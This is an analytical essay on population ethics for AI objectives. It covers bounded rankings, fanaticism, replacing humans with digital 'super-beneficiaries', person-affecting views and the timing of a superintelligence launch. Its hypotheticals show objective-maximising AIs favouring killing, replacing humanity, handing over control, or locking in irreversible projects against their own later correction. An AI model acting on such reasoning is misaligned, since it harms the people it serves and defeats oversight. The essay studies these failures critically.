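The usual way to make a ranking timid is to put an upper bound on its scores. Ng's variable-value view is bounded in this way if welfare per person is limited. A simpler example scores a population of *N* good lives at *N*/(*N* + 10 billion), so 10 billion lives score 0.5 and no population can reach 1. A system using this score would choose 10 billion lives for certain over a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10³⁰ lives, because the gamble's expected score is less than one trillionth. It would also choose a trillion lives for certain over a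 99% chance of 10³⁰, because a trillion lives score slightly more than 0.99 and the gamble's expected score is slightly less.

Under this objective, the value of creating someone depends on how many other people there are. The table compares 10 billion new lives for certain with an even chance of 30 billion or none, first in an otherwise empty world and then after 100 billion people have lived and died.

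| People who have already lived | Score of 10 billion for certain | Expected score of the gamble | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.375 | 10 billion for certain |
| 100 billion | 0.917 | 0.919 | The gamble |

The past lives are the same under both options, but they change which option the bounded objective ranks higher. The objection about ancient Egypt therefore applies here too, although the bounded objective violates separability only under risk. The objective also conflicts with Harsanyi's ex ante Pareto principle.

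Mogensen considers an S-shaped function that flattens out for very good worlds and very bad ones. A system with this function may become risk-seeking about humanity's survival if it believes that distant planets are full of miserable lives. He adds that if the curve bends slowly enough, it is almost straight over the range of any ordinary decision. The distant planets would then matter only for very large choices, which could include creating huge numbers of digital minds.

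Beckstead and Thomas give a more extreme case, adapted here with numbers that fit the objective above. Suppose there is an even chance that a distant galaxy contains 10²² happy people. One plan would create 10³⁴ people here if the galaxy is inhabited and nobody if it is empty. The other has one chance in a trillion of creating 10²² people, and can succeed only if the galaxy is empty. The first plan offers far more lives at far better odds. But if the galaxy is inhabited, the score is already within a trillionth of its maximum, so the first plan can barely raise it. The bounded objective therefore ranks the second plan higher, even though the designer adopted the bound to keep the system from betting on tiny probabilities.

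A lower bound on the score for suffering seems even harder to accept. If miserable lives lower the score by the same formula, 20 billion of them for certain count as −0.67, while an even chance of 10³⁰ counts as −0.5, so the system would choose the gamble. Without a lower bound, however, it would accept any finite amount of certain suffering to avoid even a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger amount.

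### Distant people and unbounded objectives

Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, sets out an argument that separability favours an unbounded objective. But Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that unbounded objectives have a similar problem. Wilkinson gives a short version of Russell's proof.

Suppose an extra coin is tossed before the coin-toss plan begins. Under option H, the system carries out the plan if this coin lands heads and creates nobody if it lands tails. Option T is the reverse. The two options give the same chances of the same results, so they are equally good. Suppose also that in a distant galaxy, beyond the system's control, the same plan goes ahead if the coin lands heads, with the same results as under H.

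With H, the two places together have a 1/2 chance of nobody, a 1/4 chance of four people, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on. With T, exactly one of the two places carries out the plan whichever way the extra coin lands, so the chances are 1/2 for two people, 1/4 for four, 1/8 for eight, and so on. The only difference is that T has a 1/2 chance of two people where H has a 1/2 chance of nobody, so T is now better, although nothing the system can affect has changed.

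Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, uses a related case to argue against the principle that prospects are equally good if they are identical for every possible person. Russell doesn't claim to have settled whether recklessness is right, and Wilkinson thinks that a more careful version of the argument from Egypt survives. It still matters to a designer that expected total welfare violates separability only in gambles with infinitely many possible results, while the bounded objective violates it in a choice as simple as the one in the table.

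In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Christian Tarsney suggests a weaker requirement on rankings, under which one option must rank above another only if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. Given uncertainty about how much value the rest of the world contains, this requirement is enough to favour the option with the higher expected value in many ordinary choices. It can leave bets on extremely small probabilities unsettled, so the ranking is incomplete.

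### Infinitely many people

Beckstead and Thomas note that infinite value may be possible, as far as cosmologists can currently tell. Any reckless ranking then places an arbitrarily small chance of infinitely many good lives above a guarantee of any finite number, provided the infinite outcome is better than every finite one. They imagine a distant future society that is rightly almost certain that nobody can achieve an infinite payoff. If it followed such a ranking, it would probably devote nearly all its resources to seeking one instead of building a very good finite world.

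The recommendations might not be so strange in practice, because helping humanity survive and flourish is probably also the best way to achieve any infinite value. But the reasons for them would be strange. The main reason to prevent climate change could be that our descendants might find a way to create infinite value, and the harm to billions of people would hardly count.

Infinite populations are also difficult to compare. Suppose there is a person for every whole number, positive, negative and zero. Everyone numbered 1 or higher has welfare 80, and everyone else has 40. An action would raise person 0 from 40 to 80 and affect nobody else. This seems clearly an improvement, since it is better for someone and worse for no one. Yet if we then add one to everyone's number, the new population has exactly the same pattern as the old. A ranking that ignores who occupies which position must therefore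 count the two as equally good. In finite populations, the total view can ignore who occupies which position and still count every such improvement as better, but no ranking can always do both when there are infinitely many people.

The total view gives both populations an infinite sum, so it doesn't rank the improved one higher. A bounded function of the total has the same problem, because it puts both at the upper bound. The designer could instead add up each person's gains and losses, which gives +40 here. This method works only if the same people exist under both options, which is often not the case for a system that affects who exists.

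### Limits on what the system considers

A designer could avoid the infinite cases by limiting population size. With a limit of 10⁵⁸ people, the example Arrhenius and colleagues give, expected total welfare satisfies all four axioms again. If every result above the limit counts as 10⁵⁸, the coin-toss plan becomes almost worthless, worth less than a certainty of 200 lives.

The same limit does not affect the gamble on 10³⁰ lives, because 10³⁰ is far below it. The limit would have to be below 10²² for 10 billion certain lives to rank above a one-in-a-trillion chance of the largest allowed population. Even with a limit of 10²⁰, a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the limit would rank above 10 billion certain lives. Lowering the limit further brings back the drawbacks of a bounded objective, since no further gain in numbers can make up for added risk once a plan reaches the limit. Discarding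 every plan that might exceed the limit is not workable, because almost any action has some tiny chance of leading to an enormous population.

The limit could instead apply to probabilities, with the system ignoring any outcome less likely than one in a billion. Beckstead and Thomas point out that every outcome falls below that threshold if it is described in enough detail. They construct a better rule, which considers the extremes of the range of outcomes only to break ties. But under that rule, a chance of 10⁸⁰ lives just below the threshold is no better than a chance of one life just above it. A threshold can also lead a system to ignore risks that build up. If the system judged each day separately, it would ignore a daily extinction risk of one in two billion, which comes to about one in 55,000 over a century.

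## Whether existing people may be replaced by happier ones

The total and average views can favour ending a living person's life even when the outcomes are certain. On both views, an early death counts only as a lower lifetime total of wellbeing, so people who are already alive have no special claim to go on living.

Suppose ten people would each have a lifetime welfare of 80. If one of them instead dies early with only 30, and the resources she would have used support a new person at 60, the total rises from 800 to 810, so the total view ranks the replacement higher. The average view ranks it lower, because the dead woman's shortened life still counts and the newcomer is an eleventh person, so the mean falls from 80 to about 74. The mean would rise only if the newcomer's welfare were above 130, which is the 50 lost plus the old mean of 80.

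Killing also causes grief and fear, which both views count as losses of welfare. In ordinary life, these losses are strong reasons not to kill. But a large enough gain can outweigh them, and a powerful AI system might avoid some of them by acting without warning.

An objective that averages welfare only over the people alive at each moment is more dangerous, because it excludes anyone who has died. If nine people have a welfare of 8 this year and a tenth has 3, the mean is 7.5. Killing the tenth person raises the mean to 8, even if nobody replaces them.

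### An AI that maximises human welfare

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI that has taken over the economy's main decisions and cares about human welfare. They write down a general function that such an AI might maximise. At each moment, the score for *N* people with consumption c₁ to c_N is

N^ν × u[(c₁^μ + … + c_N^μ)^(1/μ)],

where *u* converts consumption into welfare. The AI multiplies each moment's score by a discount factor and by the probability that humanity has survived until then, and adds up the results.

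The parameter μ sets the aversion to inequality. When μ is 1, only the sum of consumption matters, and as μ falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person's consumption matters. The parameter ν runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much the number of people counts. The total case has both parameters at 1, and the average case has μ at 1 and ν at 0. Growiec and Prettner say the total case leads to the largest possible population of people with lives barely worth living. In the average case, they say, the AI would prefer a small population, which could mean "anything from birth control policies to outright killing".

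Both claims need qualifying. The function as printed applies *u* to everyone's combined consumption, so in the average case the number of people makes no difference if combined consumption stays the same. The objective favours fewer people only if *u* applies to consumption per person, which is what average welfare normally means. The table uses that reading and assumes that people share 1,000 units of consumption equally and that welfare is the natural logarithm of a person's consumption, so one unit gives zero welfare.

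| People | Welfare of each | Score with ν = 0 (average) | Score with ν = 0.5 | Score with ν = 1 (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 14.6 | 46 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 23.0 | 230 |
| 368 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 19.2 | 368 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 95 |

The average case ranks ten people above any larger group, and would rank one person above ten. In the total case, the best population is about 368 people, whose lives are modest but well above the neutral level. The total view ranks a vast population just above zero over a small happy one, but it gives no reason to spread fixed resources that thinly. The case based only on the worst-off person can also favour that person's death, since the minimum would then rise, though Growiec and Prettner discuss only redistribution.

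The remark about killing comes from reasoning about the formula. Growiec and Prettner take population growth as given when they calculate how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth, so the choice of ν only changes the effective discount rate, much as in the climate models. They conclude more broadly, and it seems rightly, that an AI can sincerely pursue human welfare and still greatly harm many people if its parameters differ from those people's.

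### Super-beneficiaries and a reserve for humans

Growiec and Prettner count only human welfare. The case for replacement becomes much stronger if digital minds have welfare too. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains so much from resources that utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, would have to give it everything. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds might be like this, and call such beings super-beneficiaries. Digital minds might be cheap to create and run, and live through hundreds of years of experience in a short time.

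AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) quotes Shulman and Bostrom's view that total welfare would be much greater in the long run in a world populated by super-beneficiaries. It also describes their proposed compromise, in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%.

If welfare is proportional to resources, this reserve reduces the total welfare that could be achieved by at most 0.01%. Humans might also be better off than they are now. If digital minds made the economy 100,000 times larger, 0.01% of it would be ten times what humanity has today.

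But a system that maximises total welfare would not choose the compromise, because giving super-beneficiaries everything scores slightly higher. Designers would have to impose the reserve as a constraint or make the system give weight to another moral view. AI Frontiers objects that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. That is speculation about what people would do, but the total view does recommend this choice if the AIs are super-beneficiaries.

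### Replacing humanity one person at a time

A stepwise argument leads to a world with no humans. Suppose there are 100 humans at welfare 80, and the resources that support one of them could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times as much welfare. Replacing one human with ten super-beneficiaries raises total welfare from 8,000 to 87,920 and mean welfare from 80 to about 807. If every such replacement is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the best population in the series is the last one, with 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans.

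The total, average, critical-level, variable-value and rank-discounted formulas compared earlier all count each replacement as an improvement, and so does prioritarianism. If the prioritarian formula sums the square roots of each person's welfare, one human contributes about 9 and the ten super-beneficiaries contribute about 894. Even an additive rule that ignored all welfare above the best human level would count each replacement as an improvement, because ten lives at that level add up to more than one human life.

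The argument compares whole populations, so it leaves open whether the humans die early or were never born. On the total view, the difference hardly matters here, because cutting a life short might lose 50 units, while the ten newcomers add 80,000.

One can resist this conclusion by doubting that digital minds would have any welfare, let alone this much, or by denying that welfare is the only thing of value. Someone who thinks human culture matters in itself can say that its loss outweighs the gain, though they must then put some limit on how much welfare it is worth. A person who believes in a right not to be killed can accept that the last population is best and still refuse to bring it about, but a system that simply maximises the ranking can't refuse.

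The remaining option is to deny that each replacement is an improvement. People who hold the person-affecting view deny this because replacement makes no one better off. The human loses, and the super-beneficiaries would otherwise never have existed.

Group prioritarianism gives a different reason to keep a share of resources for humans. It adds up welfare within each group and then gives extra weight to the group that has less, so a system maximising this objective would choose to keep that share. Suppose the weighting takes the square root of each group's total. If super-beneficiaries turn resources into welfare 1,000 times as efficiently as humans, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of resources. At 10,000 times, the human share is 0.01%, the same as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. With logarithms instead of square roots, each group gets half.

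The difficulty is deciding what counts as a group. If each person is a separate group, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to the same group, it ranks populations as the total view does. Splitting a group with a total welfare of 1,000 into two groups with 500 each would raise the score from about 32 to 45, although nobody gains. A defender can prevent this by refusing to compare populations that contain different groups. But the view then can't be used to judge whether creating the super-beneficiaries would make the world better or worse.

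### Whether extinction caused by AI would be bad

Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, distinguishes three positions on human extinction and applies them to an AI that kills everyone. Almost everybody agrees that the suffering and early deaths would be bad. Supporters of equivalence views think nothing else about extinction is bad. Supporters of further-loss views think it is also bad to lose everything that would have come later, such as future happiness, art and science, and many consider this loss far greater than the deaths. Pro-extinctionists think a world without humans would be better than one in which we continue, though most reject killing as a way to reach it.

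If an AI persuades everyone, by good arguments and without pressure, to stop having children, the positions differ on whether the resulting extinction is bad. On an equivalence view, which Torres accepts with some qualifications, there is nothing bad about it, while on a further-loss view it may be one of the worst things that could happen.

The total view is usually a further-loss view, since extinction prevents a vast number of happy lives. But if happy digital minds replace us, the future still contains that welfare, and perhaps more. Some philosophers define "humanity" so that it can survive the end of our species. Bostrom has used the word for "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction but disagree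 about whether AIs may replace us. On an equivalence view, creating happy machines afterwards does not make a massacre any less bad.

### The dispute about utilitarians in AI companies

AI Frontiers' September 2026 essay claims that a large fraction of the people who build AI hold or lean towards total utilitarianism, which most of the public rejects. It argues that these people could be dangerous without wanting humans to die out. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in control of society, some insiders might release AIs capable of taking over because they think human control would sacrifice too much future AI happiness. The essay calls this an "insider threat" and suggests that the US government should block utilitarian influence once AI research depends less on individual staff.

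The essay's evidence is limited. It cites links between AI companies, especially Anthropic, and effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways to do good, but these links don't show that anyone would accept being replaced. It also cites an estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior, but this estimate comes from a single researcher, Andrew Critch. The essay says that perhaps none of the people it names endorse extinction.

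Commenters in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* replied that effective altruists worry a great deal about human extinction, and that a utilitarian may want humans to stay in control because AIs might have no welfare or might suffer. Another commenter replied that a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals instead of anyone's welfare, so the hope of happy successors is no reason to build one. One complained that the essay rejects impartiality because its conclusion is unwelcome, when slave owners would also have found the conclusions of impartiality unwelcome.

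The reply about uncertainty may fail if the objective is to maximize expected total welfare. Suppose that keeping humans in control guarantees a trillion good lives. Handing over control would end humanity, with a 1% chance that a quadrillion happy digital minds follow and a 99% chance that nothing with welfare does. The expected number of good lives is then ten trillion, so the system would hand over control despite being almost sure that the successors would feel nothing. The possibility of suffering protects humans better. If there were also a 1% chance of a quadrillion digital minds whose lives were as bad as the happy ones' were good, the expected total would be zero and the system would keep humans in control.

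AI Frontiers also objects to proposals to give control to "philosophically reflective AIs". *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to such systems once they are "aligned, coherent, and well-tested". Letting AIs make these decisions does not in itself mean letting them replace us, but if their reflection led them to the total view, human survival would depend on whether they acted on it.

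### Weighting welfare by connectedness

AI Frontiers instead recommends Eigenism, a theory by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. According to the forum discussion, he also wrote the AI Frontiers essay. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes that an agent should multiply each individual's welfare by how connected that individual is to the agent, and add up the results. Utilitarianism is the special case in which everyone's connectedness is 1, and egoism is the case in which the agent's own is 1 and everyone else's is 0.

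Hendrycks suggests measuring connectedness by shared information. An agent's pattern consists of its memories, values, relationships and other traits. Someone who carries part of that pattern gets credit for it, but shares the credit with everyone else who carries the same part. A memory that only a spouse shares therefore counts for much more than a language spoken by millions. A community can have a pattern too, and Hendrycks thinks public officials should use it when they make decisions.

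Because credit is shared, a larger population doesn't automatically score higher. Suppose a community has ten members at welfare 100. Generic traits that any newcomer would also have make up 20% of its pattern, and the rest is distinctive to the members. The members carry the whole pattern, so the community's score is 100. Now add 90 strangers at welfare 1 who carry only the generic part. They get nine-tenths of the credit for that part, or 18% of the whole pattern. That 18% is now scored at a welfare of 1 instead of 100, so the community's score falls to about 82. Adding more such strangers can never raise the score above 100, so the community has no reason to add a huge population of barely happy AIs or to substitute one for its members.

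This protection works against large numbers of newcomers but not against super-beneficiaries, whose welfare is very high. Suppose beings at welfare 10,000 replace all ten members and carry only the generic 20% of the pattern. The score rises from 100 to 2,000, so Eigenism favours the replacement. It would favour the humans only if the newcomers carried less than 1% of the pattern. Hendrycks says that generic AIs would share almost none of our history, projects or relationships. But digital minds trained on human writing might carry a good deal of our language and culture, so whether the theory favours replacement depends on how much of the pattern they carry, which nobody knows how to measure.

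It also depends on whose pattern the system uses. An AI that starts from its own pattern may be more closely connected to its copies and successors than to any human. Hendrycks recognises this danger and warns that a model with the same thin relationship to millions of users would lose nothing of itself by destroying one of them. He wants AIs to build long, private histories with particular people, so that protecting those people is in the AI's self-interest. But such an AI has less reason to protect people it has never met.

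For a fixed pattern, Eigenism gives every outcome a number and can be coherent. But two communities with different patterns will rank the same populations differently, and neither ranking is impartial. Hendrycks regards this as an advantage. Strangers still matter, but they matter less, which explains why a parent may save their own child instead of two strangers and why morality doesn't require us to give away nearly everything we have.

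*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, objects mainly to how much less strangers count than oneself in Hendrycks's theory. It calculates from his own estimates that a person should count themselves about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger. Their enjoyment of a meal would then matter more than feeding everyone in India. Hendrycks describes the estimates as illustrative, and different ones would give a less extreme ratio. The post also argues that the theory misdescribes love, because if connectedness is similarity, a parent should save a stranger's child over their own when the stranger's child resembles the parent more.

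Changing the estimates would not answer another of the post's objections. If Bob is being tortured, creating a million exact copies who are also tortured makes the outcome no worse, because the copies divide Bob's connectedness among themselves. If a being shares nothing with the agent's pattern, its connectedness is zero, so its suffering doesn't count, however severe.

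## Objectives that count only the people who already exist

A system built to serve only the people alive today would seem to have no reason to replace them with happier beings, even without a rule against it. Several proposals for safe AI use this design, which also settles many questions besides replacement.

### Serving the preferences of present people

The best-known proposal comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose *Human Compatible* (2019) sets out three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine are both scored by the person's preferences but only the person knows them. The machine then has a reason to let the person switch it off, because the person's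 attempt to do so is evidence that the machine was about to do something wrong.

When there are many people, Russell's starting point is to treat everyone equally. He imagines the machine keeping a separate model of the preferences of each of the billions of people on Earth. People who don't yet exist have no behaviour to learn from, so unless the designers add something, their lives affect the machine's score only through the wishes of people alive now. Designers could tell the machine to predict future people's preferences too, but they would have to specify which possible people to include, which is a question of population ethics.

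Russell's treatment of altruism shows how much weight future people might get. He represents a person's overall utility as their own well-being plus a "caring factor" times another person's well-being, and has the machine maximise the sum of everyone's utilities. Suppose a thousand people each care about a future child one two-thousandth as much as they care about themselves. The child's welfare then gets half the weight of one present person's in the sum. If nobody cares about the child, its welfare gets no weight, and the objective scores a happy life for the child the same as a miserable one.

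Eckersley worries in a footnote that learning methods of this kind may already commit us to person-affecting views, because they pool the preferences of existing agents, and that they could lead to a "dictatorship of the present". Economists use that phrase for rankings in which the welfare of sufficiently distant generations can never change which policy is better. An assistance game need not go that far, since most people care about their descendants, but it would count future people's welfare only to the extent that existing people care about it.

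Russell similarly accepts that a machine should give animals only as much weight as humans do, because he finds it hard to defend building one that gives them more. This argument is weaker for future people, who will be humans with preferences of their own.

Russell does not claim to have solved the problem. He says that perhaps the most important complication for treating everyone equally is the possibly vast number of people not yet born. He contrasts Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 recommended the population size that maximises total happiness, with Parfit's argument that this leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Russell suspects that "we are missing some fundamental axioms" for comparing populations of different sizes. He expects the question to become practical, because machines with enough foresight may consider plans that change the population, as China's government did with its one-child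 policy. People may also ask AI systems for climate policies, some of which would limit or reduce population. If the machines' calculations led to the Repugnant Conclusion, or to a tiny population of extremely happy people, we might regret not having made more progress. He wants the question resolved before we entrust such decisions to machines. Yet a machine built on his principles would not wait for an answer, because it would treat population size as one more thing that present people have preferences about.

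### Present people, certain people and the procreation asymmetry

Philosophers have developed several versions of the idea that only some people count. Presentism counts only the people alive when the decision is made. Necessitarianism counts everyone who will exist no matter which option the system picks, so it includes a baby due next month, whom presentism leaves out.

The two views differ less about the distant future. A large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two hardly any of the people alive would also have existed without it. Because of this non-identity problem, necessitarianism gives a system almost no reason to avoid burying toxic waste that will leak in 200 years.

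Both views also ignore the suffering of people whom the system could choose not to create. Suppose it could create someone with a welfare of −80 without affecting anyone else. That person doesn't exist yet and won't exist if the system does nothing, so neither view counts the creation as bad. Many people drawn to person-affecting views find this unacceptable. They instead accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that the misery of a possible life is a reason not to create it, but its happiness is no reason to create it.

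The asymmetry is hard to turn into a score. If a designer subtracts for bad lives and adds nothing for good ones, almost every birth lowers the expected score, because almost every birth carries some risk of a miserable life. If a child has a 99% chance of a life with welfare of 80 and a 1% chance of one with welfare of −80, the birth counts as −0.8, and the system would prevent it unless other people gained enough. Over all future births, letting humanity die out could score higher than letting it continue.

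The designer could instead add up the expected welfare of all the new people and treat any total above zero as zero. The birth is then neutral, as intended. But a system that had created a thousand people with welfare 80 could add a thousand more at −80 without lowering its score. This score also breaks the independence axiom of expected utility. Creating one person at 80 and creating nobody both score zero. But if each option has a 50% chance of being replaced by creating one person at −80, the first still scores zero and the second scores −40.

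### Broome's argument about neutral additions

Presentism is coherent at any one moment because it can add up welfare over a fixed list of people. The contradictions come from adding claims about people who might or might not exist.

The philosopher John Broome gave the standard argument. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a wellbeing of 20, or the same child with a wellbeing of 40 because of a treatment during pregnancy, and the choice affects nobody else. Many people think that adding a person with a decent life makes the world neither better nor worse. If that means "equally good", then having the child at 20 and having the child at 40 are each exactly as good as having no child, so they must be as good as each other. But 40 is better for the child and worse for nobody, so it is better than 20.

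One way to avoid the contradiction is to say that only a single welfare level is neutral, which leads back to the critical-level view. Another is to say that "neither better nor worse" doesn't mean "equally good", so the couple's options are unranked. Presentism avoids the contradiction by counting all three options as equal, since the child doesn't exist yet. A system with that objective would have no reason to provide the treatment, however cheap, unless the parents or other living people cared about the result.

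### Comparing only the people two outcomes share

Another natural rule compares two populations by the welfare of the people who exist in both. Suppose there are three possible people, p, q and r.

| Population | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | does not exist |
| Y | does not exist | 2 | 1 |
| W | 1 | does not exist | 2 |

Only q exists in both X and Y, and q is better off in Y, so Y is better than X. Only r exists in both Y and W, and r is better off in W, so W is better than Y. But only p exists in both W and X, and p is better off in X, so X is better than W. The ranking is cyclic, although each population has the same total.

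Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, credits this kind of example to Larry Temkin. He also notes that drastic reductions in population can count as improvements under the rule. If a million people could live at a welfare level of 80, the rule implies that it would be better for just one of them to exist, at 81, because the only person who exists in both outcomes is better off.

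Sakamoto also tests a much more cautious principle, which doesn't let a single person decide. It applies only when everyone but one gains and the remaining person does not lose. Someone who exists in only one of the two outcomes doesn't count as losing. His proof, applied to three people, shows that this principle also produces a cycle.

| Population | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | does not exist | 4 | 2 |
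| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | does not exist | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | does not exist |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Each population is better than the one above it for two of the three people, and Population 1 is better than Population 6 for q and r. Every small gain counts under the principle, but it gives no weight to a person disappearing at welfare level 5 and later being created again at level 1. The proof works for any number of possible people above one. With a million, 999,999 gain at every step.

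The result assumes only that the ranking has no cycles, not that it is complete or transitive. An incomplete ranking can avoid the result, but then one possible person's non-existence must sometimes prevent an outcome from being ranked as better, even though everyone else gains.

Sakamoto also proves a result with the same structure as Broome's argument. Suppose that adding or removing one person doesn't change how good an outcome is, provided everyone else's welfare stays the same. If p, q and r each have welfare 50, this outcome is exactly as good as one in which p never exists, which is exactly as good as one in which p exists at 51. Repeating these two steps for q and r leads to an outcome with all three at 51. That outcome should therefore be exactly as good as the original, although everyone is better off.

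One remedy he considers is to give non-existence a fixed value, but this has the drawbacks of a critical level. Another is to let each person's own preferences decide how good existing is for them. This is hard to apply when nobody can observe those preferences, and it can favour a society of poor people who barely want to exist over one of rich people who would rather not exist. Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that parents and children have the same preferences, but this excludes most of the conflicts the principle was meant for.

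### When new people start to count

Presentism has a different problem over time, because its objective changes as new people are born. Suppose ten people alive today will each have a lifetime welfare of 50, and a child will be born in ten years with a lifetime welfare of 60. A project would raise each of the ten to 51 but lower the child to 20. A presentist system starts the project, since the child doesn't count yet.

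Ten years later, the child counts. Reversing the damage would bring the child back to 60 and lower the other ten people by 3 each. That is a gain of 40 and a loss of 30, so the system reverses it. The ten people end up at 48 and the child at 60. If the system had done nothing, the ten would have been at 50 and the child no worse off.

A system that foresaw this would do better by its current objective by starting the project and making it irreversible. The ten people would then keep their extra point, and the child would be left at 20. An objective that counts only present people can therefore give a system a reason to stop its later self from helping people born in the meantime. This danger is more concrete than the one in Eckersley's footnote, because the system would be protecting one generation's interests against its own future judgement.

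Necessitarianism avoids the problem here because the child will be born either way and counts from the start, but it doesn't when the project affects which child is born. Designers could also fix the list of beneficiaries on the day the system starts. The objective would then stay the same, but in about 120 years everyone on the list would be dead, and the system could act only on the wishes they left behind.

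### Rankings that depend on the options, and duties

Defenders of person-affecting views can reply that these arguments assume a ranking that stays the same whatever options are available. On their view, it may be fine to have a child with welfare 20 when the only alternative is no child, but wrong when the same child could have had welfare 40. These judgements don't contradict each other, because they concern different choices.

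One simple rule of this kind has the system choose the option with the smallest total of complaints. Anyone who exists under an option has a complaint equal to the welfare they could have gained under another option in which they also exist. People with bad lives can also complain of having been created, but people who never exist have no complaints. In Broome's example, a child with welfare 20 has a complaint of 20 because the child could have had 40. Having no child and having the child with welfare 40 both produce no complaints, so the system may choose either. If X, Y and W are all available, each leaves one person with a complaint of 1, so the system may choose any of them.

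The rule still allows the cycle if the system is offered the three populations two at a time and treats each pair as a new choice. The system can avoid this by planning ahead or by remembering the options it has turned down. A more awkward result is that an extra option can make it wrong to create a happy child. Suppose a woman will have a welfare level of 50 whether or not she has a child with a welfare level of 40. She could also raise the same child's level to 41 by lowering her own to 45. If the child is created at 40, the child has a complaint of 1. If the child is created at 41, the woman has a complaint of 5. Having no child gives no one a complaint, so the rule requires her to remain childless.

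More elaborate rules might avoid this, but a designer who uses any of them gives up a population-level objective, meaning a single ranking of all populations. The system must judge each outcome relative to the other options, and a powerful system would have an enormous number of them, including many it would never have considered.

Other defenders replace the ranking with duties. A couple owe nothing to a child they never have, but if they have one, they owe that child care. Similarly, an AI system might have duties to the people it helps to create but no duty to create them. This explains the asymmetry well, because a duty to a miserable child is owed to someone, whereas a duty to create a happy child would be owed to nobody. The approach has difficulty with cases where duties conflict or a birth carries a small risk of terrible suffering. It also does not automatically escape Arrhenius's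 theorems, because they have versions about what one ought to do.

### When to launch superintelligence

The choice of whom to count can change the advice on when to launch an AI far more capable than humans. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when a launch would be best if the AI might kill everyone but might also cure ageing. He counts only the interests of people alive today.

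His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a remaining life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance of immediate universal death is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the medical assumption. If success only raised the remaining 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

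Waiting might make a launch safer. In the next model, people have a yearly death rate *m₀* of 1/40 before the launch and *m₁* of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The initial risk of catastrophe, *p₀*, shrinks at a continuous rate *r*. The best waiting time is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*)/(*m₀* − *m₁*)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, without any discounting of later years.

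| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A short wait removes most of the danger if progress is fast, but if progress is slow, waiting mostly means that more people die before the launch. The formula also implies that waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk is (*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*). If the remaining risk falls by 10% a year, a system that followed this model would therefore launch with about a 19% chance of killing everybody.

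In Bostrom's model, when the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, discounting later years by 3% a year lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. The wait drops to 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good, then rises to 8.4 if extra years are also worth less to people who already have many. He finds that giving priority to the worst-off generally favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. In another of his models, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop it quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

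The total view could lead to a very different conclusion. Suppose 10¹⁵ people will live in the future if humanity survives, and waiting a century would lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. The delay would save an expected trillion lives, while roughly eight billion people alive today would miss the benefits. *Population Ethics*, a chapter in an online textbook on utilitarianism, likewise says that the total view makes reducing such risks one of humanity's main moral priorities. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best from an impersonal perspective if they made extinction less likely. But concern for future people can still allow some risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be reasonable for humanity as a whole, while selfish actors should accept more.

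A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the calculation assumes away almost all of the moral and practical problems. Besides living long and well, existing people want their children to be happy and the world to continue. An assistance game is supposed to satisfy all of a person's preferences, including these. If everyone valued humanity's survival as much as 10,000 more years of their own life, and humanity would survive without superintelligence, the threshold in the simplest model would fall from 97% to about 12%. So the 97% figure comes from counting only existing people's life-years, and Russell's machine might give much more cautious advice about the same people.

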